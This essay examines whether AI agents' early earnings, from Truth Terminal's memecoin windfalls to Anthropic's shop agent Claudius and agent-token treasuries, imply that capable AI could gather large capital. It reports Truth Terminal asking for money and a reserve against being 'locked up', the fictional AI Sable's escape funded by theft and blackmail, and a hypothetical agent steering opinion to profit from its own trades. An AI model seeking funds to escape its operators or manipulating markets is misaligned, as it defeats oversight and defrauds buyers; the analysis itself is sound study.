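# Whether the early earnings of AI agents extrapolate to large-scale capital

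## The episodes and the two ways of reading them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. In the mid-2020s people began giving money to such agents, buying things from them and letting them trade. Most of the sums were small, but a few looked enormous. Some writers take the enormous sums as evidence that capable AI systems will easily attract capital, while others take the small ones as evidence of real limits on how much these systems can obtain. Which reading is right matters because an AI system with its own money could hire people and rent computers, and would depend much less on whoever set it up.

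### Agents, wallets and tokens

The agents in these episodes run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency agents, describes how ElizaOS, an open-source kit for building agents, does this. The software gives the model the current wallet balance, recent prices and the conversation so far. The model picks an action from a menu, such as swapping one currency for another, and the software then updates a stored memory for the next message. Trading is an optional add-on, so some ElizaOS agents cannot trade.

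An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays its bills and can switch it off. The best-known agent in these episodes is Truth Terminal, an LLM that posts jokes and provocations on the social network X. Its operator is Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. Truth Terminal's persona, the public character it presents, talks as if it were independent, but Ayrey controls the account, modifies its code and could shut it down at any moment, as Protos reported in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024).

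Much of the money in question is cryptocurrency, which is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A wallet is an address on that ledger plus a private key, the secret number that authorises payments. Any person or program with the key can spend the money, and the ledger doesn't show which one did. Yu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether software or a person had triggered the trades of four projects, even though the projects' wallet addresses were public.

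A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, and a memecoin is a token whose price depends only on attention. Some agent projects sell a token to the public and keep a treasury, which is the assets in the agent's or project's wallet. The values of the token and the treasury can differ greatly. For some of the agents that Yu and colleagues studied, the tokens together were worth more than 10,000 times the assets under management. For established projects in decentralised finance (lending and trading services that run on blockchains), the ratio was below one.

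### Market capitalisation, revenue, profit and money in hand

Market capitalisation is a token's latest price times the number of tokens. Suppose a project issues a billion tokens and one person buys a hundred of them for a dollar. The price is now one cent, the market capitalisation is $10 million, and the project has received one dollar.

The most startling stories about Truth Terminal cite the value of memecoins, not money the account received. An anonymous developer created one of these coins, GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Protos valued GOAT at $225 million in 2024, and that October the venture capitalists Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) put it at $300 million in *Truth Terminal*. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that one memecoin linked to the account rose above $1 billion before settling at around $80 million.

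Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the AI company's office. Claudius made sales but lost money over its first months, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

Money in hand is what an agent or its operator could spend today. For a wallet of memecoins, that amount depends on liquidity, which is how much of an asset the owner can sell before the sale pushes the price down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) cites an online tracker that put Truth Terminal's portfolio at $51,107,958 on the day of writing, and adds that most of this would disappear if the AI started selling. The $51 million was largely a paper gain, a rise in the quoted value of something the owner has not yet sold.

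Yu and colleagues list $17,485 for Truth Terminal on 30 November 2025, nearly three thousand times less than the other count. Agent tokens fell by 88 to 99% in the first half of 2025, but even a 99% fall would explain only a hundredfold difference. Either most of the assets had moved or the two counts cover different wallets, so neither number deserves much weight on its own.

### Four kinds of money

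A gift or windfall is money received through attention or luck, with nothing sold in return, such as the roughly $50,000 in bitcoin that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal in July 2024. Earned income is payment for goods, services or prize work, such as Claudius's takings. Trading gains come from buying assets and selling them for more. Operator capital is money that someone gives the agent to run a business or a trading account. It is not a gain, though it sits in the same wallet and looks the same from outside.

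The sorting matters because gifts are evidence about the donors, while a shop's takings are evidence about the agent's competence and its customers. Starting capital mostly reflects the operator's trust or curiosity. Token sales are hard to classify. Buyers of the token of Eliza, a trading agent built on ElizaOS, funded a treasury for the agent to trade with, so their money resembles operator capital. Buyers of a pure memecoin are closer to gamblers, and their money goes mainly to whoever sold them the coin.

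| Date | Agent or project | Sum | Kind of money | Who held it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Truth Terminal | about $50,000 in bitcoin | gift | Ayrey, as the account's owner | Protos |
| October 2024 | GOAT memecoin | $300 million market capitalisation | none of the four | holders of the token | Horowitz and Andreessen |
| By September 2025 | Truth Terminal | $51,107,958 on paper | windfall, mostly unsold | wallets under the account's name | Yudkowsky and Soares |
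| First half of 2025 | Claudius, first phase | a net loss | operator capital and sales | Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs | Anthropic |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Claudius, second phase | $2,649.20 in sales, part-way through the quarter | earned income | the same; a human checked purchases | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Truth Terminal | $17,485 | remains of windfalls | the project | Yu and colleagues |
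| November 2025 | Eliza (formerly ai16z) | $138,957 | token sale, for trading | project treasury | Yu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | AIXBT, which posts trading tips | $3,393 | memecoin launch | project wallet | Yu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between LLMs | $42,400 | operator capital | the organiser | Yu and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Giza, 30,000 agents | $6,888,486 | customers' capital | individual customers' wallets | Yu and colleagues |
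| October 2024 to November 2025 | Eleven agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain | over $30 million on paper | trading gains, unsold | project treasuries | Yu and colleagues |

The single-project figures for November 2025 are balances, not profits. Claudius's sales figure comes from a message by a second AI agent that Anthropic had installed as the shop's manager. The same message gives the amount remaining to reach a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, which differs by about $64 from the amount implied by the sales figure, so that figure is approximate at best.

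### The existence-proof reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book argues that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Along the way they have to say how a system that exists only on computers could act in the physical world. Their answer is that it could pay people, which raises the question of where it would get the money. In 2015, they write, they might have replied that it could guess a bank password, and in 2020 that it could find a badly defended crypto wallet. Now they point to Truth Terminal, which asked for financial independence so that it could rent its own server, and got bitcoin from Andreessen and tokens from someone else. (A later chapter puts the account's rise in 2023. It began posting in June 2024.)

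Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system that can pay people can get physical work done.
2. People have already handed money to an AI system that asked for it.
3. Such people will not stop as AI systems get smarter, and some will become keener.
4. So a capable AI system would not be stuck for want of money.

The $51 million was mostly paper wealth, but this does not weaken the argument much. The second premise requires only one case, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the account had enough money to hire somebody.

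The premise that the money went "to an AI system" is also open to question. Protos argued that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey and that both men were playing along with a good story. Burt Helm, writing in The Information, similarly described the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. Horowitz and Andreessen, however, call the chatbot autonomous and say the grant went to the bot. If the donors were really backing an artist, the case shows that an AI persona is good at raising money for its owner. That is still somewhat useful to an AI system whose owner does what it asks, but it is a weaker result.

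Others accept the premise without being pessimistic about it. Horowitz and Andreessen treat the episode as a promising combination of AI and crypto. In the Collective Intelligence Project interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Zarinah Agnew asks what happens once AI systems take part in the economy as "semi-autonomous actors with their own resources and influence".

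Critics of the book have mostly focused on other issues. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) does not discuss Truth Terminal, but it calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", saying that the authors use facts about present AI when they help and fall back on pure theory when they don't. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book rests on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. Their complaint hardly fits the Truth Terminal passage, which names a donor and gives a dollar figure.

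Collier's charge fits better, since the book describes one spectacular agent and leaves out the many that made next to nothing. She also sees a tension in using today's systems as evidence while holding that future ones will be radically different. On this one point, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they use Truth Terminal to show that some people will give money to an AI persona for fun, and that people will not change as quickly as AI systems do. But one case is not enough to establish how often people will do this or how much they will give.

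### The ceiling reading

Sceptics start from the ordinary agent, and from the human work behind the famous one. Protos called the viral version of the Truth Terminal story fake news. Yu and colleagues looked at ten prominent investment projects and found that three actively traded with pooled money. Two ran passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. The developers of ElizaOS told them that LLMs "cannot trade well" without human insight. Put as an argument:

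1. Since late 2024 anyone has been able to launch an agent and try to make money with it, so the typical result is a fair measure of what agents can get.
2. The typical agent holds little, and most people who bought into one have lost money.
3. The causes lie in the agents and their markets. Models misjudge trades and customers, and people still have to approve payments and clear up mistakes.
4. So the early earnings reveal a ceiling, which a few windfalls do not lift.

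The second premise is well supported. AIXBT's token had 421,080 holders when the wallet contained $3,393, which is less than a cent per holder. Among tokens linked to the eleven Solana treasuries, 925,323 holders lost a combined $191.7 million, and the median return was negative on every platform.

Those losses also partly support the other reading, because they show that a great many people put money into ventures with an AI label. But the money did not stay with the agents. The top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all the gains, about $1.81 billion.

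The first premise is the problem. When almost anyone can launch an agent, the typical agent mainly reflects who chooses to launch one, and Yu and colleagues themselves describe a first-generation market that lets in naive and speculative projects. The earnings of such projects are a poor guide to what a careful one could earn.

The level of earnings also changes over time. Claudius lost money running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. By December 2025, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures had largely eliminated its loss-making weeks, and even those newer models are now old. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a robust one, and its staff kept talking Claudius into foolish deals.

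The sceptics' evidence is stronger than their conclusion, at least when they conclude that improved models would hit the same ceiling. Anthropic claims much less, as do Yu and colleagues; both describe an early stage. Small totals cannot show which limits would remain with a better model, so each limit has to be examined separately.

### What counts as large-scale

Much of the disagreement comes from the different sums each side has in mind. Gifts could cover the small cost of hiring one person for an afternoon. Sable, the fictional AI whose escape Yudkowsky and Soares narrate in the middle of their book, needs much more money because it needs thousands of processors. They list theft from crypto exchanges and banks as its first sources of money, followed by blackmail and paid work under a false identity. They later include a popular social media account as one scheme among many, and allow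 that getting millions from admirers might be a little harder by then.

Large-scale capital here means a sum that has grown by orders of magnitude, from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions or more, and that the agent can direct. The agent chooses where the money goes, and payments go through without a person approving each one.

Truth Terminal comes closest in terms of growth. On paper, its portfolio was worth about a thousand times Andreessen's gift, but most of it could not have been converted to cash, and Ayrey had the final say over the account. Giza's agents handled nearly $7 million, or about $230 per agent, all of it customers' money. In Alpha Arena, the models chose and placed their own trades, but with $42,400 of someone else's money.

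## How attention became money for an AI persona

Truth Terminal's money came in stages between July 2024 and January 2025. Marc Andreessen gave it bitcoin, strangers sent it tokens, and some of those tokens then rose enormously in price. Many retellings say that an AI launched its own cryptocurrency and got rich, which greatly exaggerates the AI's role and omits many of the people involved.

### The persona and its audience

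In March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website on which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talked to each other endlessly. In one conversation they invented a religion around goatse, an obscene image used to shock people since the early days of the web. Ayrey wrote a mock-academic paper about the religion, with Claude as co-author. He then trained Llama, an open model from Meta, on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations, according to *truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

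The new bot's character was partly an accident. Blake Dodge reports in *Slop World* that Ayrey wanted a copy of himself but got the code wrong, so the training data consisted mostly of the provocations that Claude had refused to go along with. The bot was vulgar and funny, and it said it didn't want to be deleted.

Ayrey connected the bot to X on 17 June 2024. It had only a few dozen followers until Andreessen followed it, according to The Information, and his posts then drew attention to it. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that it had 113,000 followers by October. The investor therefore came before the large audience and brought some of it with him.

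### The $50,000 grant

Ayrey had posted a picture of the bot's plans for a hypothetical $5 million. On 8 July Andreessen replied with a call for the bot's freedom, and he and the bot began to bargain in public. The bot asked for its own processor and $10,000 to $15,000 for further training. It also wanted a stipend for Ayrey and a reserve of $20,000 to $30,000 "in case I get locked up", Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin. Whoever controlled the receiving wallet soon moved most of it through a series of other wallets, according to the Daily Dot.

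Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional research grant to the bot "and its creator", according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. On his own podcast, he said more bluntly that the payment amounted to sending money to Ayrey, although he really had negotiated with the bot, according to the translated transcript in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024).

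This mostly supports Protos, which argued that Andreessen knew he was funding a person. But Andreessen also said that Ayrey had sent him many of the bot's background logs, which persuaded him that the bot really did talk like this. He seems to have been paying for an AI that amused him, while knowing that Ayrey would hold the money.

Little happened financially for the next three months. During the bargaining, the bot had proposed a token that only people who interacted with it enough could buy. Squiffs writes that users responded by "farming" interactions with it, and that this gradually slowed until GOAT appeared. So some of the audience was there hoping to make money.

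### Who made GOAT

An anonymous person made GOAT. The bot could not have made it at the time, because Ayrey had given it no tool for creating a currency.

The LessWrong post's timeline begins at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October 2024, when the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. At 11:17 p.m. an X user linked the account to a newly created coin of that name. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later it said it did. The Information reports that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey, which does not fit this timeline. Traders who had already bought GOAT were also coaxing the bot to talk about it.

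*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on how people talk with chatbots, also puts the post first, then the coin, then the endorsement. Ayrey said of the coin that the bot "didn't actually make it".

The coin's creator used pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. Pump.fun sells new coins along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) notes that this automatically penalises late buyers. The first buyers get far more coins for their money, but they profit only if others buy after them. This coin's first buyers therefore had a strong reason to get a popular bot to talk about it.

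GOAT launched at a market capitalisation of $4,000 and soon reached $19 million. On Tuesday 15 October, an X account known for alarming posts about AI posted that Andreessen had helped an AI "escape into the wild" and that the AI had "spawned" a coin worth $150 million. DL News reports that the coin had doubled in value by the end of the day, as people who had misread the post claimed that a chatbot had created its own cryptocurrency. The mistake about who made GOAT began while the price was still rising and probably helped it rise. The coin reached $300 million that Thursday, passed $800 million within two weeks of launch and later peaked at $1.3 billion.

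It is hard to say how much of this the bot caused, because memecoin prices are easy to manipulate. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price over three months and found clear evidence of manipulation in 82.6% of them. In one common method, a small, well-placed purchase sharply raises the price. The 82.6% figure is a base rate for such coins and does not show that anyone manipulated GOAT.

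There is better evidence that the bot's endorsements had some effect. On 21 October it briefly endorsed a different coin, Russell, which rose 30% within hours. But that is far smaller than the rise from $4,000 to $300 million, most of which must have come from buyers drawing in other buyers.

### Gifts to the wallet

The bot owned no GOAT at the start. Strangers sent it coins after an X user prompted it to post the address of a Solana wallet, which Ayrey appears to have created. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), dated 15 October, listed 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet, worth about $635,000, and total holdings of about $656,000. That was roughly 0.2% of the $300 million in the headlines. Blockworks put the combined holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3% of all GOAT, all of it received as gifts.

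Most of the other donors were advertising new coins. The wallet's contents were public, so sending it a coin showed the coin's name to everyone who looked. By late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them without real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*.

Fans searching the old Claude conversations found an outline for a coin called SCOOP, with half the supply reserved for its founder. They created the coin and sent half the supply to the bot as a gift. That half was quoted at over $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million later that morning. The fans had given up very little, because they had made the coins themselves.

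Fartcoin was another coin inspired by the bot's posts. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* describes an "initial $40k investment" that grew to $25 million. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* makes clear that the initial sum was a donation. The rest of the $25 million came from other traders' enthusiasm for the coin. The relevant measure of how much people will give to an AI is therefore the $40,000, which is close to what Andreessen gave.

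### Why paper wealth overstates usable wealth

Many memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a shared pot that contains both the coin and ordinary currency. A trader puts one into the pot and takes the other out, and a formula sets the price. The standard formula keeps the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars constant, so a pool that uses it is called a constant-product pool.

Suppose a pool contains 10 million tokens and $1 million. The price is $1 million divided by 10 million, or $0.10 per token. Someone who owns another 40 million tokens has $4 million on paper.

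Now they sell everything, which brings the pool to 50 million tokens. The product of tokens and dollars must stay at 10 million × 1 million, so the pool keeps $200,000 and the seller receives the other $800,000, a fifth of the paper value. The price falls 96%, to $0.004 per token.

In general, if a pool has X tokens and Y dollars, someone who sells s tokens receives

Y × s / (X + s)

which here is $1 million × 40/50. The fraction s / (X + s) is always below one, so no sale can yield more than the $1 million in the pool, however many tokens the seller has. Small holdings do much better. Selling 400,000 tokens, worth $40,000 on paper, would bring in about $38,500. (These figures ignore fees.) What matters is the size of the holding compared with the pool.

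Real sellers can also sell slowly and hope that new buyers refill the pool, or find a private buyer. But if a wallet is famous, other owners of the coin can watch it on the blockchain and rush to sell first. Selling was especially awkward for Truth Terminal. People had bought these coins because the bot seemed to like them, and a large sale from its wallet would have suggested that it no longer did.

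The bot's assets therefore differed greatly in how close to their quoted value they could be sold. Bitcoin trades in an enormous market, so Andreessen's gift could have been sold for nearly its full price. The GOAT was a small share of a heavily traded coin and could probably have been sold for much of its quoted value at the time. But nobody could have sold half the supply of SCOOP, a new joke coin, for anything close to $4.4 million.

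Ayrey and a financial committee eventually turned some of the paper wealth into money. They accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin and completed the sale on 21 January 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. They sold privately to avoid crashing the price, and the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the market. Vasileva says they sold most of the donated Fartcoin and moved the rest, worth over $7.4 million on paper, to a new address.

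### What became of the money

The quoted values cover different things, so they don't form a single series.

| Date | Quoted value | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | about $50,000 | the bitcoin grant | Protos |
| 15 October 2024 | about $656,000 | the Solana wallet, nearly all GOAT | Arkham |
| Late October 2024 | over $7 million, then $4.4 million | SCOOP alone | Blockworks |
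| Undated | $25 million | Fartcoin alone | CoinGape |
| January 2025 | over $7.4 million | Fartcoin left after the private sale | Vasileva |
| By September 2025 | $51,107,958 | the portfolio on an online tracker | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | the project's assets under management | Yu and colleagues |

The last two figures probably differ because the $17,485 covers only a wallet that Ayrey had mostly emptied into others. The Fartcoin moved to a different address in January, and CoinGape's undated *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that Ayrey announced a final migration of the whole treasury.

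The bot's stated wishes for the money included, at various times, its own server farm in a forest, a film about goatse and time to write poetry. One purchase did come from its own request, although Ayrey controlled the money. Andreessen said the bot had expressed frustration that it could post only text, so it gave Ayrey $1,000 of the grant to build it an image generator. It then began posting pictures. In practice, Ayrey was paying himself for an afternoon or two of programming.

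The rest is less clear. Part of the Fartcoin money went on more GOAT, which fits the bot's devotion to promoting goatse but doesn't make the bot more independent. In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to manage the assets, and he said it could afford to hire a team, make grants and buy graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. ChainCatcher reports only that the foundation could do these things, not that it had. The $1,000 image generator is the only purchase for the bot's own purposes whose price is known.

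### What the AI had to be good at

The AI's abilities mattered most at the beginning. It had to write posts that people wanted to read, stay in character for months and answer a potential donor with a priced list of requests. Language models from a few years earlier could not have done these things well.

But none of it required an especially strong model. Truth Terminal ran on a Llama model that Andreessen called medium-sized, while much stronger ones were available. On the podcast, he and Horowitz complained that the big companies' chatbots sounded like scolding schoolteachers. Unlike the stronger models, Truth Terminal would post obscene jokes, and its owner let it. It was also funny partly because it was an AI. A human comedian posting the same jokes would have had a harder time getting $50,000 from Andreessen, and an even harder time inspiring a religion.

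After the grant, the bot made money mostly by being famous. Donors sent it tokens because other people were watching its wallet, and they would have done so whether or not the bot understood what a token was. A person created GOAT, and the bot only had to write a sentence or two to endorse it. Its endorsements were also easy to get. Dodge reports that the bot once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. At the height of the frenzy, Ayrey complained that every continuation the model produced was an advertisement for some coin.

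In late October 2024, the bot could not sign transactions, so people had to do all the selling to turn tokens into cash.

Some of these gaps are in the agent's tools rather than its intelligence, and an operator can close them. An agent with a working wallet could create its own coin, keep a large share and sell it gradually. It could also buy a coin cheaply just before endorsing it. The LessWrong post describes a version of this as a risk, in which an AI with a popular account steers opinion to suit its own trades. Such an agent could have captured far more than 0.3% of GOAT. Its profits would still have depended on how much money other people put in, and on those people not noticing what it was doing.

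The post's own timeline is poor support for its further claim that the episode proves AI can manipulate markets. A stranger made the coin, Ayrey asked the question, and traders with coins to sell encouraged the answer. The bot influenced prices, as the Russell episode suggests, but there's little sign that it did so to carry out a plan.

### What one case proves

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on people being willing to give money to an AI that asks for it. Andreessen's grant is decent evidence that some are, since he attached no conditions. The bot had told him that it wanted its own hardware and a reserve in case someone locked it up. Few requests would worry a safety researcher more than these, but Andreessen found them charming. His reaction shows that such requests don't always put donors off.

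The rest of the money is much weaker evidence of generosity towards AI systems. People who sent tokens were mostly buying publicity with coins that had cost them little or nothing, and people who bought GOAT gave the bot nothing. Neither group had to care whether Truth Terminal ever got its server. The $51 million therefore mostly reflects how memecoin traders behaved in 2024 and 2025. The strong evidence is a single gift of about $50,000 from a rich investor who was already making small research grants to people doing similar experiments.

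A gift of that size could pay somebody to do a job, but it doesn't show whether an AI could raise millions this way, or whether donors would give to an AI with no owner. Andreessen knew that Ayrey would hold the money, and he might have thought harder about sending $50,000 to a program accountable to nobody. He was also paying partly for the novelty of bargaining with a chatbot, and that novelty would be gone when the next chatbot asked.

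## Whether attention windfalls recur

Thousands of agents appeared in the year after GOAT, many with a token to sell. Their results are a better guide than Truth Terminal's to what a new agent can expect to earn from attention. A few made very large gains on paper, nearly all at the same time, and most made almost nothing.

### The agent-token boom

Two pieces of software made it easy to join in. ElizaOS, the kit for building agents, became popular in October 2024 through ai16z, the investment collective behind the trading agent Eliza. That same month Virtuals Protocol, a website for launching agents on the Base blockchain, began selling agents' tokens along a bonding curve, much as pump.fun did with memecoins. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most of these were basic connections to other software and that few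 could trade in any advanced way.

Agent token prices rose and fell together. Yu and colleagues dated the peaks of ten tokens, and six came between 2 and 14 January 2025. Eliza's was by far the largest, with a market capitalisation of $2.7 billion on 9 January. The timing suggests that shared enthusiasm for AI agents moved the prices more than anything the individual projects did. It also makes the six windfalls closer to one lucky event than to six separate ones.

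The treasuries mostly filled up days or weeks after their tokens peaked, and they received a small part of the wealth reported in headlines. Eliza's treasury peaked at $23 million, less than 1% of the token's total nominal value at its peak.

### How Yu and colleagues measured profit

Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 crypto projects that described themselves as AI, of which 1,035 claimed to invest or to give investment advice. They calculated profits for eleven projects on Solana: seven built on ElizaOS, plus Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. Each had a treasury with a public address, a token with a trading history and visible trades. Most of the 1,035 would not have met these requirements, so the eleven are probably better than average. Virtuals agents were left out because their buyers must first acquire the platform's own currency, which makes it hard to tell who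 was betting on which agent.

The calculation uses each wallet's balance at the end of each day. It treats an increase as a purchase and a decrease as a sale, both at that day's median price, and assumes that a wallet sells its oldest tokens first. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 each, buys another 100 at $3, and then sells 100 at $2. The sale counts against the first hundred, which gives a realised gain of $100. The remaining 100 tokens cost $300 and are now worth $200, an unrealised loss of $100, so the wallet's total profit is zero.

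The method's weakness is that it treats gifts as purchases. Someone who receives a million free tokens when the price is $1 each appears to have spent $1 million. If the price then falls by 93%, they appear to have lost $930,000, though they paid nothing. This is realistic because Truth Terminal's own wallet received many free tokens.

Yu and Sui list Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, as an affiliation, and Zhao lists Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Both firms would benefit from a healthy market in agent tokens. The paper's interpretation of its results is favorable, treating them as the early problems of an immature market, but the results themselves do little to promote the tokens.

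### What the treasuries and the holders made

The token holders' combined loss of $191.7 million dates from the end of February 2026, when the eleven treasuries were $34.3 million up.

The $34.3 million treasury figure is hard to interpret because it includes gains on tokens that had left the treasuries. The method counts every token that leaves as sold, though some may only have moved to another wallet. Eliza's treasury shows a large gain, but it never held more than $23 million, and by November 2025 it held less than 1% of that. Several of the smaller treasuries lost money, as did Truth Terminal's.

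The holders' results vary so much that a single total hides most of what happened. These are four of the eleven projects, as Yu and colleagues report them:

| Project | Wallets | Mean profit | Median profit | Largest gain | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | $158.2 million | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | $84 | −$0.01 | $7.0 million | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | $38 | −$0.19 | $20.1 million | 23.7% |
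| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | $28,900 | 6.2% |

Across all eleven projects, 62% of wallets lost money and 28% made money. The top 1% of winning wallets, 2,590 in total, took most of the gains, making about $700,000 each. The remaining winners averaged about $1,600.

The $191.7 million loss is also concentrated in one project. Multiplying each project's mean by its number of wallets shows that Aiccelerate DAO, with about 1% of the wallets, accounts for roughly $166 million of it. One of its wallets lost $56.7 million. That wallet may belong to an unlucky investor, but the method would also record such a loss for an insider who received free tokens near the peak. The total is therefore poor evidence that the public lost $190 million on AI agents. The eleven medians are more reliable, and they put the typical holder's loss between zero and $30.

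The paper gives two figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, and doesn't reconcile them. Eliza's holders alone were up $2.45 billion at one point. Whichever figure is right, the gains were gone within about a year. Agent tokens fell by 93% on average from their highs, while SOL, Solana's own currency, fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period.

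### What was left by September 2026

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the longest follow-up in *Web3 × AI Agents*, which they later extended to 1 September 2026. They took 275 AI-agent tokens that had a market capitalisation on 6 April 2025, after the crash, and looked them up again seventeen months later.

Of the 275, 195 still traded. Their combined value had fallen from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion, a further drop of 36.4%. The 80 that disappeared had accounted for only $236 million, so nearly all of the loss came from the surviving tokens.

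These totals are larger than those of Yu and colleagues because they include infrastructure, such as general-purpose blockchains that agents can run on. A smaller group of 59 surviving projects kept 76% of its combined 2025 value, but the median project kept only 21.8%. The combined figure mostly reflects two projects, which held 70.5% of the remaining value. Agents that trade or manage money did worst, keeping a median of 9%, though that figure is based on only a few projects.

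New tokens kept appearing anyway. Shen and colleagues counted 979 in September 2026, with a median value of $234,397. Ten of them accounted for 57.8% of the total value. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every token is worth the same and 1 when one token accounts for all the value, was 0.938. They describe the typical token as dormant rather than early-stage.

This is less damning because the data from Shen and colleagues exclude pure AI memecoins, the category most like GOAT, and so can't show whether another joke coin could take off. Work on a project can also continue when its token has little value. Among 364 projects with both a token and public code, 107 were still under active development although the token was worth less than $1 million. Two of the 59 projects also grew more than twelvefold in a falling market.

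### Why the famous cases mislead

People hear about Truth Terminal and Eliza because of how much money was involved, while an agent that receives $4 for a month of posting jokes goes unnoticed. Anyone who estimates an agent's prospects from the well-known cases is using the largest results out of thousands.

This can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 agents ask the public for money, and 900 get $10 each, 90 get $1,000 each, 9 get $100,000 each, and 1 gets $9 million.

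- The median is $10.
- The mean is about $10,000, more than 990 of the 1,000 agents received.
- The maximum is $9 million.

Without the luckiest agent, the mean falls to $1,000. A researcher who sampled 100 of these agents at random would have a 90% chance of missing that one, and would then estimate average earnings at a tenth of the true average or less. A journalist looking for the most interesting agent would find the lucky one immediately. All three numbers are correct, but only the median describes what the next agent is likely to earn.

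In such a population, the record also rises with the number of attempts. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an agent gets more than x dollars is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest amount anyone gets and α determines how quickly large sums become rare. The largest of n results is then typically around m × n^(1/α). If m is $10 and α is 1, the record among 1,000 agents will be somewhere around $10,000, and among 17,000 agents around $170,000. The agents needn't have improved at all. A bigger windfall in a later year is therefore weak evidence of better agents unless someone also counts how many tried.

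There are good counts of memecoin launches. A pump.fun coin "graduates" when people have bought enough of it for the site to move it to an ordinary market. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) found that fewer than 2% of coins graduated even on the best day between October and December 2024, the months of GOAT and Eliza. In *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026) counted 655,770 new coins in September 2025, of which 4,338 graduated, about one in 150. Graduation is itself a modest success, since it happens at a market capitalisation of about $69,000, which takes only about $14,000 of buyers' money. At $300 million, GOAT was worth more than 4,000 times the graduation threshold.

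But many of these attempts involved little effort. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents on blockchains, and classed 49.5% of the entries as empty and another 47% as mass-produced from templates and then abandoned. Only 0.9% were genuine, active agents. A careful operator with a funny, capable agent should expect better odds than one in 150, though it's hard to say how much better.

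### Novelty and luck

Research on attention in other settings helps to explain both the skew and the short life of the boom. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied digg.com, a website where a million users voted for news stories. In their model, the number of people who know a story at time t is

N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) × N_{t−1}

Here X_t is a random growth rate and r_t is the story's remaining novelty, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero.

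The multiplication makes outcomes very unequal. A story that grows by 20% a step has six times its original audience after ten steps, and one that grows by 30% has nearly fourteen times. Growth then stops as r_t shrinks. Wu and Huberman followed 1,110 stories minute by minute and found that novelty decayed quickly at first and then more slowly, with a half-life of 69 minutes.

The 69-minute figure is a poor guide to AI agents because it partly reflects how long digg.com kept a story on its front page, and Wu and Huberman say the rate of decay depends on the medium. A persona can also post something new every day, as Truth Terminal did. The pattern of quick growth followed by boredom probably carries over. But the model assumes that every story starts out new, and people probably don't see the hundredth AI with a wallet that way.

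Luck matters as well, and an experiment has tested its effect. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could compare how the same songs fared among similar listeners.

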